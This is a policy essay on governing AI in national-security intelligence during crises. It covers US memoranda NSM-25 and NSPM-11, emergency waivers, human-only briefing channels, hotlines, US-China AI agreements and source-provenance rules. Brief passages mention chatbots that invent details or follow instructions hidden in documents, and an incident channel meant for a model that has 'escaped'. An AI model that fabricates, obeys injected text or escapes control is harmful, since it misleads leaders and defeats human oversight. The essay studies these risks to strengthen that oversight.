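In this case, it would be better to tie the restriction to the action. Before ordering armed force against another country's ship, a commander would have to establish whether AI had produced the central claim and, if so, have a person check it against the underlying evidence. This rule would apply wherever the analyst worked and whichever country had sent the ship. It would not need a declaration, because a proposal to board the ship would trigger it.

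It takes effect late, perhaps after aircraft are in the air and commanders have grown used to the idea. It would also miss advice that shapes a crisis without leading to any one order, such as weeks of summaries that exaggerate an opponent's hostility. A declaration is better suited to such gradual errors.

### The October 2024 framework

The United States has already had permanent rules for some of these uses of AI. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), on AI in national security. The White House's accompanying *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) set out what agencies could not do with AI and what they had to do before using it.

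One prohibition in the framework barred agencies from producing and disseminating reports or intelligence analysis "based solely on AI outputs" without warnings clear enough for readers to recognise them as AI-only. The framework therefore allowed such reports if they were clearly labelled. The word "solely" also left a large gap, since an analyst who rewrote two sentences of a machine's draft could argue that the result was no longer AI-only.

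The framework was still formally in force for almost all of spring 2026, so the ban may have applied to the report about the Chinese ship. AI had supplied the report's conclusion and format without its readers' knowledge, but an analyst had chosen what to enter, so it is arguable whether the report rested "solely" on AI outputs. No public account indicates that anyone raised this question at the time. A rule covering any AI-generated key judgment would have left less room for dispute.

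Another clause prohibited agencies from removing a human "in the loop" for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Because of the word "informing", the clause covered the advice before the decision as well as the launch order. This was the closest American policy came to a rule on what leaders hear in a nuclear crisis. But it still allowed AI to contribute to that advice, and an officer who read an AI summary aloud to the president would arguably have complied. The wording came from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so the policy predated the framework.

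Agencies could pursue "high-impact" uses, which were less restricted than the prohibited ones, once they had safeguards in place. The White House presumed that using AI as the sole means of producing and disseminating finished intelligence was high-impact. It also applied the label to any AI output that served as a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to national security, which could have included an AI system's advice on whether to board a ship.

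For such uses, agencies had to assess the risks in writing, test the system in a realistic setting, train its operators and guard against automation bias. They could use a system only if its benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks. Realistic testing matters most for crises, because a deadline can change how a model behaves, as it did in Payne's simulations.

### Why emergency waivers loosen the rules

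An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these safeguards for a particular system for up to a year, and could renew the waiver. The officer had to find in writing that the safeguard would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations" or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The White House required the officer to report each waiver to agency leaders immediately and to the national security adviser within three days. Waivers applied only to the safeguards, so the officer could not use one to drop the warning on an AI-only report or to remove the human from nuclear decisions.

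The case for a waiver grows stronger in a crisis. Suppose a realistic test of a new summarising tool takes a week. In a quiet month, that delay matters little. When war may start within days, it could keep the tool from analysts until the danger has passed, and an officer could easily call that unacceptable. But an untested tool's mistakes also do more harm during those days, which is the reason for tightening the rules. The grounds for a waiver focus more on the harm a safeguard may cause than on the harm it prevents.

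A crisis makes both delay and error more harmful, so a sound crisis rule would loosen requirements for warnings that cannot wait and tighten them for actions that can wait and cannot be reversed. Loosening makes sense for a missile warning, where delay is usually the greater danger. Tightening makes sense for a proposal to board a ship, because an extra hour may do little harm, while nobody can undo a firefight between two navies if the boarding starts one.

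Waivers would still be necessary under the stricter proposal, because no drafter can foresee every emergency. They would need to be much narrower than the framework's, perhaps covering one use for 24 hours, with approval from someone who is not running the operation. The framework had two features worth copying. A chief AI officer had to reassess each waiver after any significant change in the conditions of use, which would surely include a declared crisis. The officer also could not delegate the power to grant waivers, which protects against casual permissions but leaves an agency dependent on one person being reachable at any hour.

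### What NSPM-11 changed

On 5 June 2026 President Trump replaced the Biden memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". The new memorandum does not name the framework, but "associated guidance" very likely includes it, because NSM-25 had called for it. The new text contains no ban on unlabelled AI-only reports, no nuclear clause and no high-impact category.

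Much of the general policy remains in force. Agencies must still test and validate AI systems, and commanders and agency heads are still accountable for lawful use. The memorandum also leaves the legal authority of agency heads intact, so a CIA director could keep the old warning requirement, or add a crisis rule, as internal policy. Either would be harder to defend inside the government because of the memorandum's instruction to remove "unnecessary barriers" to adoption.

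The White House also set deadlines for new rules. The orders most relevant to intelligence and advice were:

| Order | Who must carry it out | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Update Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | Secretary of War, the administration's title for the defence secretary | 3 September 2026 |
| Issue a policy on AI use in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget director | 3 September 2026 |
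| Issue a classified annex | Not specified | 3 September 2026 |
| Speed up the purchase of advanced models from several suppliers | Secretary of War, director of national intelligence and heads of agencies with intelligence arms | 3 October 2026 |
| Submit standard methods for testing and verifying AI | Secretary of War, through the NSA director, and the director of national intelligence | 3 October 2026 |

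None of the resulting documents appears to be public as of early December 2026. The annex would be secret anyway, and agencies may have finished some of the others without releasing them. The policy on AI in national security systems matters most here, because it could restore part of what the framework contained. Under the memorandum, it should match the rules for civilian agencies as far as is appropriate. Those rules, which the budget office issued in April 2025, also have a high-impact category and allow waivers for safeguards that would unacceptably impede critical operations. The new policy could easily include both, and so again allow weaker safeguards in an emergency.

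NSPM-11 has its own waiver process, but it applies to contracts. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but may make exceptions of up to a year for needs such as "operational imperatives". These exceptions let an agency keep a supplier and do not affect whether anyone checks the supplier's output.

Another provision requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially alter a system on which the military depends without the government's knowledge and approval. The provision followed a dispute in which Anthropic refused to drop contractual limits on the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. An AI company would probably need the government's agreement to switch off its model's strategic advice during a nuclear standoff, so crisis restrictions have to come from the government.

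The administration argues that the old rules made Americans less safe. In the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), it calls NSM-25 outdated and says it burdened adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single suppliers. It wants soldiers and intelligence officers to have the best models when they most need them, and it wants responsibility to rest with the chain of command. A commander who must answer for a bad decision does have a reason to ask where the intelligence came from. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that often calls for AI safeguards, also welcomed the update in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* (Rocco).

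The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objects that the memorandum gives agencies little guidance on how to protect rights. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) contrasts the memorandum with the framework, which named prohibited uses and set minimum practices. EPIC is mainly concerned with surveillance and privacy, but its complaint applies equally to advice for leaders, because "Commanders remain accountable" gives an analyst no guidance on what to write at the top of a report that a chatbot drafted.

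Two former officials take positions between these in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. Both consider the memorandum a serious attempt at accountability. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks it treats both speed and safeguards as requirements, and wants Congress to write its main elements into law. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change in the policy but doubts that this White House will carry it out responsibly.

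Horowitz's reading is more accurate for the broad principles than for intelligence reports. Both administrations' policies include testing and human responsibility. The duty to warn readers when a report came entirely from AI was specific, easy to follow and easy for an inspector to check, but nothing in the public text replaces it.

Agencies have issued some guidance on AI since June, though it is not clear that NSPM-11 prompted it. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes guidance that took effect on 8 September. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the department will try using AI in its classification processes. The pilot could matter in a crisis because a document's classification helps determine who may read it. An AI system that classifies a report too highly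 could keep it from someone who would have spotted an error in it.

Staffing may limit any new rule as much as its wording does. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the Pentagon's responsible-AI programme in October 2026. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office in charge had filled three of ten authorised positions by February, and that 29 of the programme's 64 planned efforts were unfinished in April. Its working council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) adds that officials told the auditors AI projects did not always follow the department's guidelines closely. An office with these problems in peacetime is unlikely to be able to process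 dozens of waiver requests during a confrontation with China.

### Weapons rules and the European comparison

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is the Pentagon's best-known rule on human control. The Department of Defense last revised it in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and that certain autonomous weapons go through senior review. The directive covers only weapons. If a commander reads in a chatbot's answer that a ship is carrying nuclear components and sends armed men aboard, the directive does not apply to the chatbot.

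Some researchers want a wider scope. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system itself. INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* also judges the directive insufficient for what AI can now do in analysis and command. Even the CSIS definition would probably not cover software that assesses an enemy's intentions, because that software doesn't select targets.

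The update that NSPM-11 ordered was still pending in late July, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) described continuing disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means. The September deadline has since passed with no public sign of a revised text. The 2023 version lets a senior official waive most of its review requirements for urgent military need, so it too can be loosened under pressure. AGORA, a catalogue of AI laws and proposals, lists a provision that would require Congress to be told within 30 days why any such waiver was issued and how long it is expected to last, but a crisis could easily be over by then.

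The European Union's AI Act of 2024 offers no stricter model for advice to leaders, because it excludes systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public agency or a private company operates them. The Act can still cover a system that a ministry also uses for ordinary policing, but not one used only to brief a prime minister on a foreign threat.

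Where the Act does apply, it also allows exceptions for emergencies. National authorities may let a high-risk system into use before it has passed the required assessment, for a limited time and for exceptional reasons such as public security. In urgent cases, police and civil protection agencies may start using a system without permission and request it during or after use. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard the results. Permission after the fact suits a crisis better than a waiver that takes days to obtain, but discarding the results would work badly for intelligence, because a president who had read an AI assessment warning of an attack would still remember it after the agency deleted it.

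## Human-only channels

A human-only channel is meant to give a president a view that AI has not shaped, preferably before the president reads an AI assessment, since nobody can unread one. The term could cover a hotline between two presidents, a briefer who has personally read the sources, or an admiral on a secure telephone, and a rule that works for one of these may not work for the others.

### Hotlines, briefers and commanders

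A leader-to-leader channel carries statements of intent, such as "our missile unit is on an exercise and will return on Friday". A few drafters, translators and operators handle the message, and the other leader receives a text or hears a voice. Each government can check its own end fairly well by inspecting the terminal, keeping it off other networks, making the drafters work on paper in a room without devices, and saving their drafts. But it cannot check the other end. If Beijing sends four careful paragraphs, nobody in Washington can tell whether a chatbot wrote them, because software for detecting machine-written text is unreliable, particularly on short, formal passages.

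In an analyst-to-leader channel, a small group reads chosen sources in the original, forms a judgement without AI and sends one of its members to brief the leader. For the missile call, the group would need the recording itself, a linguist's own translation, photographs that a person has examined and the unit's history. The leader gets a spoken judgement, a short written version and the chance to ask questions.

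The agency could give this group terminals without AI tools, log every document it opens and have each author sign a statement. Ordinary software is harder to police because search engines rank results and word processors suggest rewrites, and an analyst may not think of either as AI. A supervisor could also ask the analyst to defend the judgement without notes. Someone who had only edited a machine's draft would probably struggle, though a person with a good memory might succeed.

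In a commander-to-leader channel, the commander tells the leader what a force has seen and done. Watch officers at a command centre connect the call, and the commander ideally separates what the crew observed from what the commander infers. This is often the quickest channel, but confirming that no AI was involved is hardest here. A radar display may already include a software-generated estimate of what a contact is, and the commander's staff may have been using a decision-support system before the call. The leader can at least ask whether a person saw the reported event with their own eyes.

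People using a human-only channel also need to check that the voice on the line is real. Shanahan (2025), a retired air force general who led Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that adversaries could use deepfake audio or video to fabricate statements by senior leaders in a crisis. To confirm that a commander is speaking, an aide could call back on a known line or ask for a code that the two offices had exchanged in person.

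### How strict the rule could be

"No AI" can mean several things, depending on how far back along the chain the rule reaches.

| Rule | What it forbids | What could still happen to the missile call |
|---|---|---|
| No AI in transmission | AI that translates, shortens or alters the message between sender and reader | A chatbot could write the whole assessment before an analyst sends it |
| No AI in drafting | All of the above, plus AI that writes, summarises or proposes judgements | An analyst could rely on a machine translation of a call that software selected |
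| No AI anywhere upstream | All of the above, plus AI in collection, translation and sorting | Probably nothing, because nobody would have found the call |

For the last entry, suppose an antenna picks up the call along with hundreds of thousands of others that day. Software recognises one officer's voice, transcribes the conversation, translates it as "we will move" and ranks it among the 200 items most worth reading. A linguist opens it only after these steps.

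The linguist can replay the recording to correct the translation, but cannot correct the software's selection of calls. If the same officer called back ten minutes later to say that the exercise was off, and the software ranked that call 40,000th, the linguist would not know it existed. An analyst could then write an assessment entirely by hand, from recordings that people had translated, and the software would still have shaped what the leader learned by leaving out the second call.

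To keep a channel human-only, an agency would have to stop using software to choose what people read, but it does not have enough linguists to listen to everything. It could do without the software for a handful of sources. Officers might pick one telephone line in advance and have people listen to it continuously. An agent's report or a diplomat's account of a conversation might also qualify, provided nobody had used AI to find the agent. A channel built only from such sources could accurately be called human-only, but it might contain little on a particular night.

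Nobody could easily certify that no AI had been used upstream, even in the nuclear system, where one would expect the tightest control. Shanahan counts more than 100 separate nuclear command, control and communications systems in the US Air Force alone, and far more ordinary networks and sensors that feed into them or could. Removing AI from all of them might also make a crisis more dangerous. Messmer (2025) argues in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that AI in early warning could detect an attack sooner, giving leaders more time to decide and de-escalate.

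A workable rule would ban AI from drafting and require people to check the original material for the few items on which the judgement depends. If the assessment rests on the missile call and two photographs, a linguist replays the call and a person examines the photographs. The briefer tells the leader that software selected the call from a much larger collection. The group also looks at one or two sources that people chose without software, so it has some chance of noticing what the sorting missed.

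### The Washington–Moscow hotline

The Cuban missile crisis led to the best-known leader-to-leader channel. A long letter that Khrushchev sent on 26 October 1962 took hours to reach Kennedy, and Moscow issued a second, tougher one before Kennedy had answered. When Khrushchev accepted a settlement on 28 October, Radio Moscow read his letter on air because that was quicker than sending it through diplomats.

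The American and Soviet governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963 and opened it on 30 August. It was a teleprinter link, not the red telephone shown in films. Its main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. The American terminal was in the Pentagon. Washington wrote in English and Moscow in Russian, and the receiving side translated. Operators encrypted each message with a random key tape used only once, which made the traffic very hard for an outsider to read or forge. They also tested the line every hour, often with harmless passages of literature.

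Text has several advantages over speech. Leaders on the telephone may answer in anger, and their interpreters have only seconds to choose a word. The sender of a written message can reread it before sending it, the recipient's translators can debate a phrase, and both sides keep the same record.

The written record proved useful in June 1967, during the Six-Day War. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, warned President Johnson over the hotline that Moscow might take action, including military action, if Israel did not stop fighting. Llewellyn Thompson, the US ambassador to Moscow, was in the room in Washington and checked the Russian text to confirm that it included the word "military". If the warning had come by telephone, he could have relied only on the interpreter's memory.

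Text now has a drawback it did not have in 1963, because language models handle it so well. An official at either end could use AI to translate faster or polish a reply, and the other side would not notice. The original arrangement still suggests a sensible rule, in which each leader's staff write in their own language, a human translator at the receiving end produces the version the other leader reads, and the original stays beside it. A machine translation could serve as a second opinion once the translator has finished.

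A hotline also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon asked for a secure call between the two countries' defence chiefs, but China declined.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not binding. Messmer proposes extending it to all nuclear-armed states or, if they cannot agree on a joint text, having each leader make the promise separately.

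The two governments' next agreement, reached during Xi's state visit to the United States in September 2026, was to begin a dialogue on AI and set up a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. The official accounts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) match almost word for word, except that the White House uses the president's preferred term, "super intelligence" or SI, where Beijing uses AI. The article's headline likens the channel to a nuclear hotline, which goes further than either quoted account.

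US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants the United States and China to be able to warn each other promptly about serious incidents involving their own AI models. But public statements do not specify who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The channel therefore seems intended for messages such as "one of our models has escaped and may attack your networks". In an emergency somebody might use it to explain a troop movement, but the published wording does not provide for that. The wording also does not ban using AI to draft or translate the messages. This matters more here than on an ordinary hotline, because a government might be reporting a fault in the same model that its staff use for translation.

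Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This covers far more than nuclear weapons, but the terms are vague. Boarding a single ship may not count as a major operation, and a person who presses a button on a machine's advice is enough to meet the requirement for human involvement.

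The agreement's status is also uncertain. Voice of America, in its November 2026 report *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, did not find it in any written statement released after the talks. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, quotes China's account, in which the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". That aim is broader, and the quoted words do not mention military operations. Until one of the governments publishes a text, Bessent's description is the main evidence that the two leaders agreed on anything so specific.

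Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, called for crisis hotlines with China on AI in a speech at the Doha Forum on 5 December 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*. Euronews' *UK spy chief warns of AI risks and calls for collective action* (2026) quotes Metreweli as saying "We must talk" to China. The proposal came ten weeks after Washington and Beijing announced their incident channel, which suggests that Metreweli does not think one bilateral channel is enough. Metreweli also urged developers to keep humans involved in all key decisions, according to Claims Journal's *British Spy Chief Warns of AI's 'Catastrophic Risks' And Cyber Disruption Ahead* (2026).

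### Humans who decide and humans who inform

The Lima statement, Bessent's account of Shenzhen and Metreweli's appeal to developers all concern who makes decisions. A president could honour all three and still go to war because of an AI's account of events that no human had checked. For example, an AI summary might describe the missile unit as moving to launch positions but omit the call in which the officer cancelled the exercise. The president could read it, think hard and personally order a strike.

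Shanahan thinks this indirect influence is the neglected part of the nuclear problem. Shanahan sees no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its formal procedures for nuclear decisions, but thinks AI will almost certainly enter neighbouring systems such as intelligence and surveillance. Leaders may then not know that AI has shaped their beliefs, and in a real crisis they may have no time to ask.

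Some governments have at least stated the wider idea. In a 2022 working paper for the United Nations, France, Britain and the United States promised human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The Biden administration's 2024 framework used the same phrase. Shanahan points out that the working paper does not mention AI. The US State Department included the same language in the original draft of its declaration on military AI but removed it from the published version.

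Governments can promise that humans will decide and still keep all their AI tools, because they use those tools before the decision is made. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping the AI subordinate to human authority.

A promise about how leaders are informed would take effort to keep. It might require that, before a president considers using nuclear weapons, at least one assessment comes from a person who has examined the underlying evidence and reached a judgement before seeing the AI's. That could be a small team if there are days to spare, or one officer's spoken opinion if missiles may already be in the air. Shanahan asks only that staff disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

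Neither requirement would work well as a treaty, because China and the United States cannot inspect what each other's briefers have read or which papers reach each other's leaders. Each government would have to adopt them for its own protection. It has good reason to do so, since a leader misled by a false report endangers their own country first.

### The Gulf of Tonkin

Humans distort information too, and critics of human-only channels could cite the false report of a second North Vietnamese attack in August 1964 as a strong example. Robert Hanyok's study of the intercepts, which the NSA released in 2005, traces how the mistake grew.

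On 4 August an American listening post in South Vietnam misread North Vietnamese naval messages as preparations for an attack and sent a CRITIC. The sailors were trying to salvage boats damaged in the real fight two days earlier. The warning reached two American destroyers, and that night, in poor weather, their crews reported one torpedo after another. Their commander, Captain John Herrick, doubted the reports. He blamed freak weather effects on the radar and "overeager" sonar operators, and recommended a complete evaluation before any further action.

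Officials in Washington looked to the intercepts to settle whether the attack had happened. One, which appeared to be a North Vietnamese report on the battle, helped persuade Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, that it had. Hanyok found that this intercept described the fighting of 2 August and that the NSA's translation had run two messages together. The translation also reported that the North Vietnamese had sacrificed two "ships", where a version from the field had two "comrades".

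Hanyok concluded that the NSA gave the administration the intercepts that supported the claim of an attack and withheld the great majority, which did not. He thought the first errors were honest mistakes that people inside the agency then covered up, and he found no sign that the White House had told them to.

Anyone who proposes a human-only channel because people are more truthful than machines has to explain this case, and probably can't.

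The same episode supports a better argument for the channel, which is that conflicting reports can prompt officials to check the evidence. That night, Washington received a confident but mistaken report from analysts and, by a separate route, doubts from the commander that turned out to be right. If a rule had required officials to hold the air strikes until they could explain the disagreement, they would have had to go back to the original messages. Instead, they trusted the intercept over the commander's doubts.

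The two routes were also less separate than they looked. The crews were listening for torpedoes partly because the CRITIC had led them to expect an attack. A second route is worth much less if the first has already shaped what its people expect, which is one more reason for a human-only team to report first. A serious disagreement should also have a fixed consequence, such as an hour's delay for any action that can wait.

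### A second route that fails differently

A human-only channel can be useful even if it is less accurate than the AI-assisted one. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the AI-assisted assessment is wrong one time in 20 and the human-only assessment one time in ten. A leader who could have only one should take the AI-assisted assessment. But if the errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in only one case in 200.

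The drawback is that the human and AI assessments would often disagree. In about 14 per cent of cases one would be right and the other wrong, and in roughly two-thirds of those the humans would be wrong. A leader who always sided with the humans would therefore do worse than one who relied on the AI alone. Disagreement is a useful reason to re-examine the evidence, but it is little guide to which assessment is right.

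The calculation assumes that the errors are unrelated, which is never entirely true. A forged shipping document could fool both a chatbot and a tired analyst, and two teams that work from the same mistranslated call will repeat the same mistake. Still, people and language models tend to go wrong in different ways. An analyst may shade a judgement to please a superior, which a chatbot has no career reason to do, but a chatbot may invent a detail that no analyst would dare to, or follow instructions hidden in a document that a person would just find odd.

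Petrov's disbelief in 1983 is an example of what a person can add. According to Messmer, the Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. Petrov thought it unlikely that the United States would begin a nuclear war with only five, and he knew that the system was new and relatively untested. He did not report an attack, and the system turned out to have mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles.

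Both of Petrov's reasons came from outside the system's data. Messmer adds that because there have been so few nuclear crises, a model will have been trained on very little data from them, and may misread signals that a person with some knowledge of the other side would question. But Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for breaking protocol. Officers who expect that treatment will learn to agree with the machine, so an agency that wants a second opinion would have to protect the people who give it.

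### Whether staff could still work unaided

The channel also needs people who can do the job without AI. If the CIA keeps to its plans, leaders in a 2030 crisis could be relying on analysts who have never written an assessment without it. No public study appears to have measured how intelligence analysts perform when they lose their AI tools, and the nearest evidence comes from pilots and doctors.

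In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and gradually switched off the automation. The pilots could mostly still read the instruments and handle the controls, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots who stayed mentally engaged while the automation flew kept those skills better.

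If analysts are like pilots, they would still write clear sentences after years of working with AI. They would be more likely to lose the skills for which a leader would want a human-only channel, such as asking what else might explain the missile unit's movements or noticing that an expected report had not arrived.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The share in which the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent within months. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may account for some of the fall. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that experts who stop using a tool will immediately perform as well as they did before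 they had it.

Losing a skill is also a smaller problem than never having learned it. An analyst with 15 years' experience before AI may need a few days' practice, while a recruit who has only edited AI drafts would need training from the beginning. The agency might do better to have new analysts work without AI for their first months.

Drills for experienced staff would need to resemble the real switch to working without AI. One morning, without notice, a manager could take away six analysts' AI tools, including the ranking in their search software, and give them recordings and photographs on a live problem. They would brief a senior official that evening. Another team would work on the same problem with its usual tools, and a reviewer would compare what each team had missed and how confident it had been. An exercise on an old, well-known case would be easier to organise but would mostly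 test memory.

Linguists could practise on a random sample of the calls that software had ranked lowest. This would keep up their skills and give the agency an estimate of what the sorting misses, which it needs anyway.

Leaders and their aides should also take part in rehearsals. A president used to instant answers may mistake "we don't know yet" for incompetence and go back to the chatbot. It would be better to find that out in a rehearsal, when an adviser can explain why the human team needs another hour.

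Nobody knows how often such drills would be needed. An agency could start with monthly drills for each team, then space them further apart until performance started to slip. Each drill takes experienced people away from current work, so managers will be tempted to postpone it whenever the news is bad.

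## Provenance requirements that show leaders where a report came from

Even a well-practised human-only team can cover only a few questions at a time, so most of what leaders read in a crisis will still have passed through software. Under a provenance requirement, staff can keep using the software as long as they record what it did. A leader could then see whether a report about a photograph came from several people who had examined it or was a chatbot's guess.

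### What belongs in the record

A useful record for a satellite photograph of the missile unit's base starts with which satellite took it and when. The time matters because a base shown in a six-hour-old picture may have emptied since. The record then lists each transformation, such as cropping, sharpening or summarising, and the person or program that carried it out.

When someone uses AI for a report, the record must include the model's name and version, because an update can change its answers. It must also include the exact prompt and the unedited reply. The same model may answer "What are these trucks?" and "Are these missile fuel trucks?" differently. Some of this is already routine in civilian work. The US Geological Survey asks its scientists to disclose the name and version of any AI tool and the date they used it.

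The record should also name the person who checked the item and describe the check. "Checked by Major Smith" could mean that the major only corrected the spelling, whereas "replayed the recording and agreed with the translation" shows a later reader what was checked. Where the record gives a confidence figure, it should explain what the figure measures. A model's 90 per cent score for recognising a truck measures how well the image matches other images of trucks, which is very different from an analyst's confidence that the unit is preparing to fire.

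Allies need these details too, because one country's report may reach another country's leader. Major General Paul Lynch, who directs NATO's intelligence policy, said in May 2026 that sharing AI-processed intelligence means asking "whose model to use on what training data", with what assumptions and what confidence threshold (Military Times, 2026).

Even a complete record will not explain why a model gave its answer. According to NSDPI's *Expert Panel Scrutinizes the Tradecraft Implications of AI* (2026), Amy McAuliffe of the University of Notre Dame told a University of Virginia conference that nobody in government or industry yet has AI that can explain this. An investigator can rerun the prompt and read the sources, but cannot get the explanation that a human analyst could give.

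### How one guess becomes two sources

Records of a report's origin are easy to lose because people in a hurry shorten what they pass on. In this invented example, a guess about some trucks passes through four people in one morning.

| Who handles it | What they pass on | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| An imagery analyst using a chatbot | "Six covered trucks at the base at 06:10. Chatbot suggests missile fuel trucks, low confidence. Nobody has checked." | Nothing yet |
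| A watch officer, retyping the main point into an email | "Six missile fuel trucks at the base at 06:10." | The chatbot, its low confidence and the lack of a check |
| An army desk officer, writing for generals | "Imagery indicates that the unit is fuelling its missiles." | The trucks and the time |
| An analyst at a second agency, whose AI tool summarises the email with forty other documents | "Reporting suggests that launch preparations have begun." | The email, and with it any link to the photograph |

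The president's briefer receives the last two versions of the report from different agencies, in different words, and tells the president that two agencies agree. Nobody has lied, and each person did roughly what their job required.

Treating the two reports as independent can cause a large error. Suppose the staff initially put the chance that the unit was fuelling at 20 per cent, and a report like this is four times as likely if the unit is fuelling as if it is not. One report would raise the chance to 50 per cent, and two independent reports would raise it to 80 per cent. Here both reports come from one guess, so the correct figure is still 50 per cent, or less if a low-confidence guess deserves less weight than an ordinary report.

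Intelligence reports reached leaders without warnings about their sources long before chatbots existed. In May 2002 the Defense Intelligence Agency warned that an Iraqi defector who had described mobile biological weapons laboratories was a fabricator. But the agency did not recall his earlier report, and nobody connected the warning to it. His claim went into the National Intelligence Estimate that October and into Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations in February 2003, where it seemed to corroborate another defector, code-named Curveball, who had also invented his story.

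AI makes it harder to spot when two reports rely on the same source. Analysts used to notice when the same odd phrase turned up in both, but a chatbot rewords what it summarises. An AI tool that searches government databases may also find an earlier AI guess there and present it as evidence for a new one.

The usual remedy is to give the photograph an identifying number that every later program carries forward automatically. The briefer's software could then show that both reports came from the same photograph. If an analyst later decided that the trucks were carrying food, a correction could also reach everyone who had relied on the first guess. Sending corrections may be the more valuable use in a crisis, when first reports are often wrong.

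The weak point is the watch officer's email, because an officer who retypes an item may leave out the number. Agencies could remove most of the temptation to retype by making it quicker to forward the item. The number would still be lost in telephone calls and spoken briefings unless people got into the habit of reading it aloud.

### What American rules already require

The main American rule on sources is ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (Directive 206, January 2015). Analysts must add a numbered endnote whenever they cite a source directly or a judgement depends on one. The note gives the source's producer, its date and a label that lets a reader find it. Analysts also describe the source's quality, including its age, possible bias and the chance that an adversary planted it.

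Each note should cite "the most original source" that presents the information in a form suitable for analysis. If both offices had followed this in the truck example, they would have tried to trace the email back to the photograph. But a picture of six covered trucks means little to an army desk officer, who could reasonably cite the watch officer's text under the condition about form. The directive also strongly encourages, but does not require, a short statement of which sources matter most and which ones really corroborate each other. An analyst writing that statement would have had the best chance of noticing that there was only one photograph.

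The directive does not mention AI, but one of its record-keeping clauses suits chatbots well. When analysts cite something that their agency does not store systematically, the agency must keep a copy for at least a year. The examples include "a chat session transcript", though in 2015 the drafters presumably meant conversations between people.

Its crisis clause is less helpful because, like the emergency waivers for AI safeguards, it loosens the rules when danger rises. If urgent needs in a crisis make full sourcing infeasible, an agency may send out an assessment without it and reissue the assessment with its sources within 30 days. The worst of the Cuban missile crisis was over in less than half that time, so a president could act on an unsourced assessment and face the consequences before seeing the sources.

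A better version would still let authors add endnotes later, but would require one line about sources on even the fastest assessment, such as "Rests on one photograph; a chatbot identified the trucks; nobody has confirmed it." This takes seconds to write if the author knows the sources, and the requirement gives an author who doesn't know them a good reason to ask.

Directive 206 is also limited to types of finished intelligence that agencies have put on a central list. It doesn't cover raw reporting, and it might not cover a hurried report from a military command.

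The sourcing rules first covered AI in December 2024, when ODNI issued Intelligence Community Standard 206-01 on citing public and commercial information. It replaced a 2017 version that had never been public, according to Federal News Network. According to Zubic's *ICS 206–01*, analysts must now document an AI tool's name, its model version and settings, the origin of its training data, and performance measures such as precision and recall.

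Precision is the share of a system's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. A truck detector with 95 per cent precision and 40 per cent recall is rarely wrong when it reports a truck, but it misses most trucks. A leader who hears "no missile trucks found" needs to know the detector's recall far more than its precision.

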